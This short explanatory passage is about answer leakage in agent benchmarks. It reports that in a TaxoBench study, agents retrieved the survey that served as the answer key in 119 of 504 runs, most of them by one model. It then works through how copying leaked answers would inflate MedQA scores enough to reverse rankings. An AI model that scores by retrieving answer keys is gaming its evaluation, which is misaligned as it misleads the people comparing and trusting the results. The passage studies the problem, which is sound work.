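*TaxoBench* (2026) reports that leaks were concentrated in the weakest agents. It asked seven agents to find and organise the papers covered by each of 72 expert surveys, and counted how often an agent retrieved the survey itself, whose reference list could serve as an answer key. This happened 119 times in 504 runs, and Qwen alone accounted for 77 of the 119 cases. A weak agent isn't necessarily a small one, and the task is very different from answering factual questions.

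The search tool may matter more than the model's size, because leak rates on the same 100 MedQA questions ranged from 0% to 60%. Size could still affect how much an agent gains from a leak. If a small agent would answer 70% of the leaked questions correctly without help and a large one 90%, copying every leaked answer correctly on 3% of the benchmark would add 0.9 points to the small agent's score and 0.3 to the large one's. At Agents-A1's leak rate of 11.2%, the gains would be 3.4 and 1.1 points, enough to reverse the ranking of two agents with similar scores.
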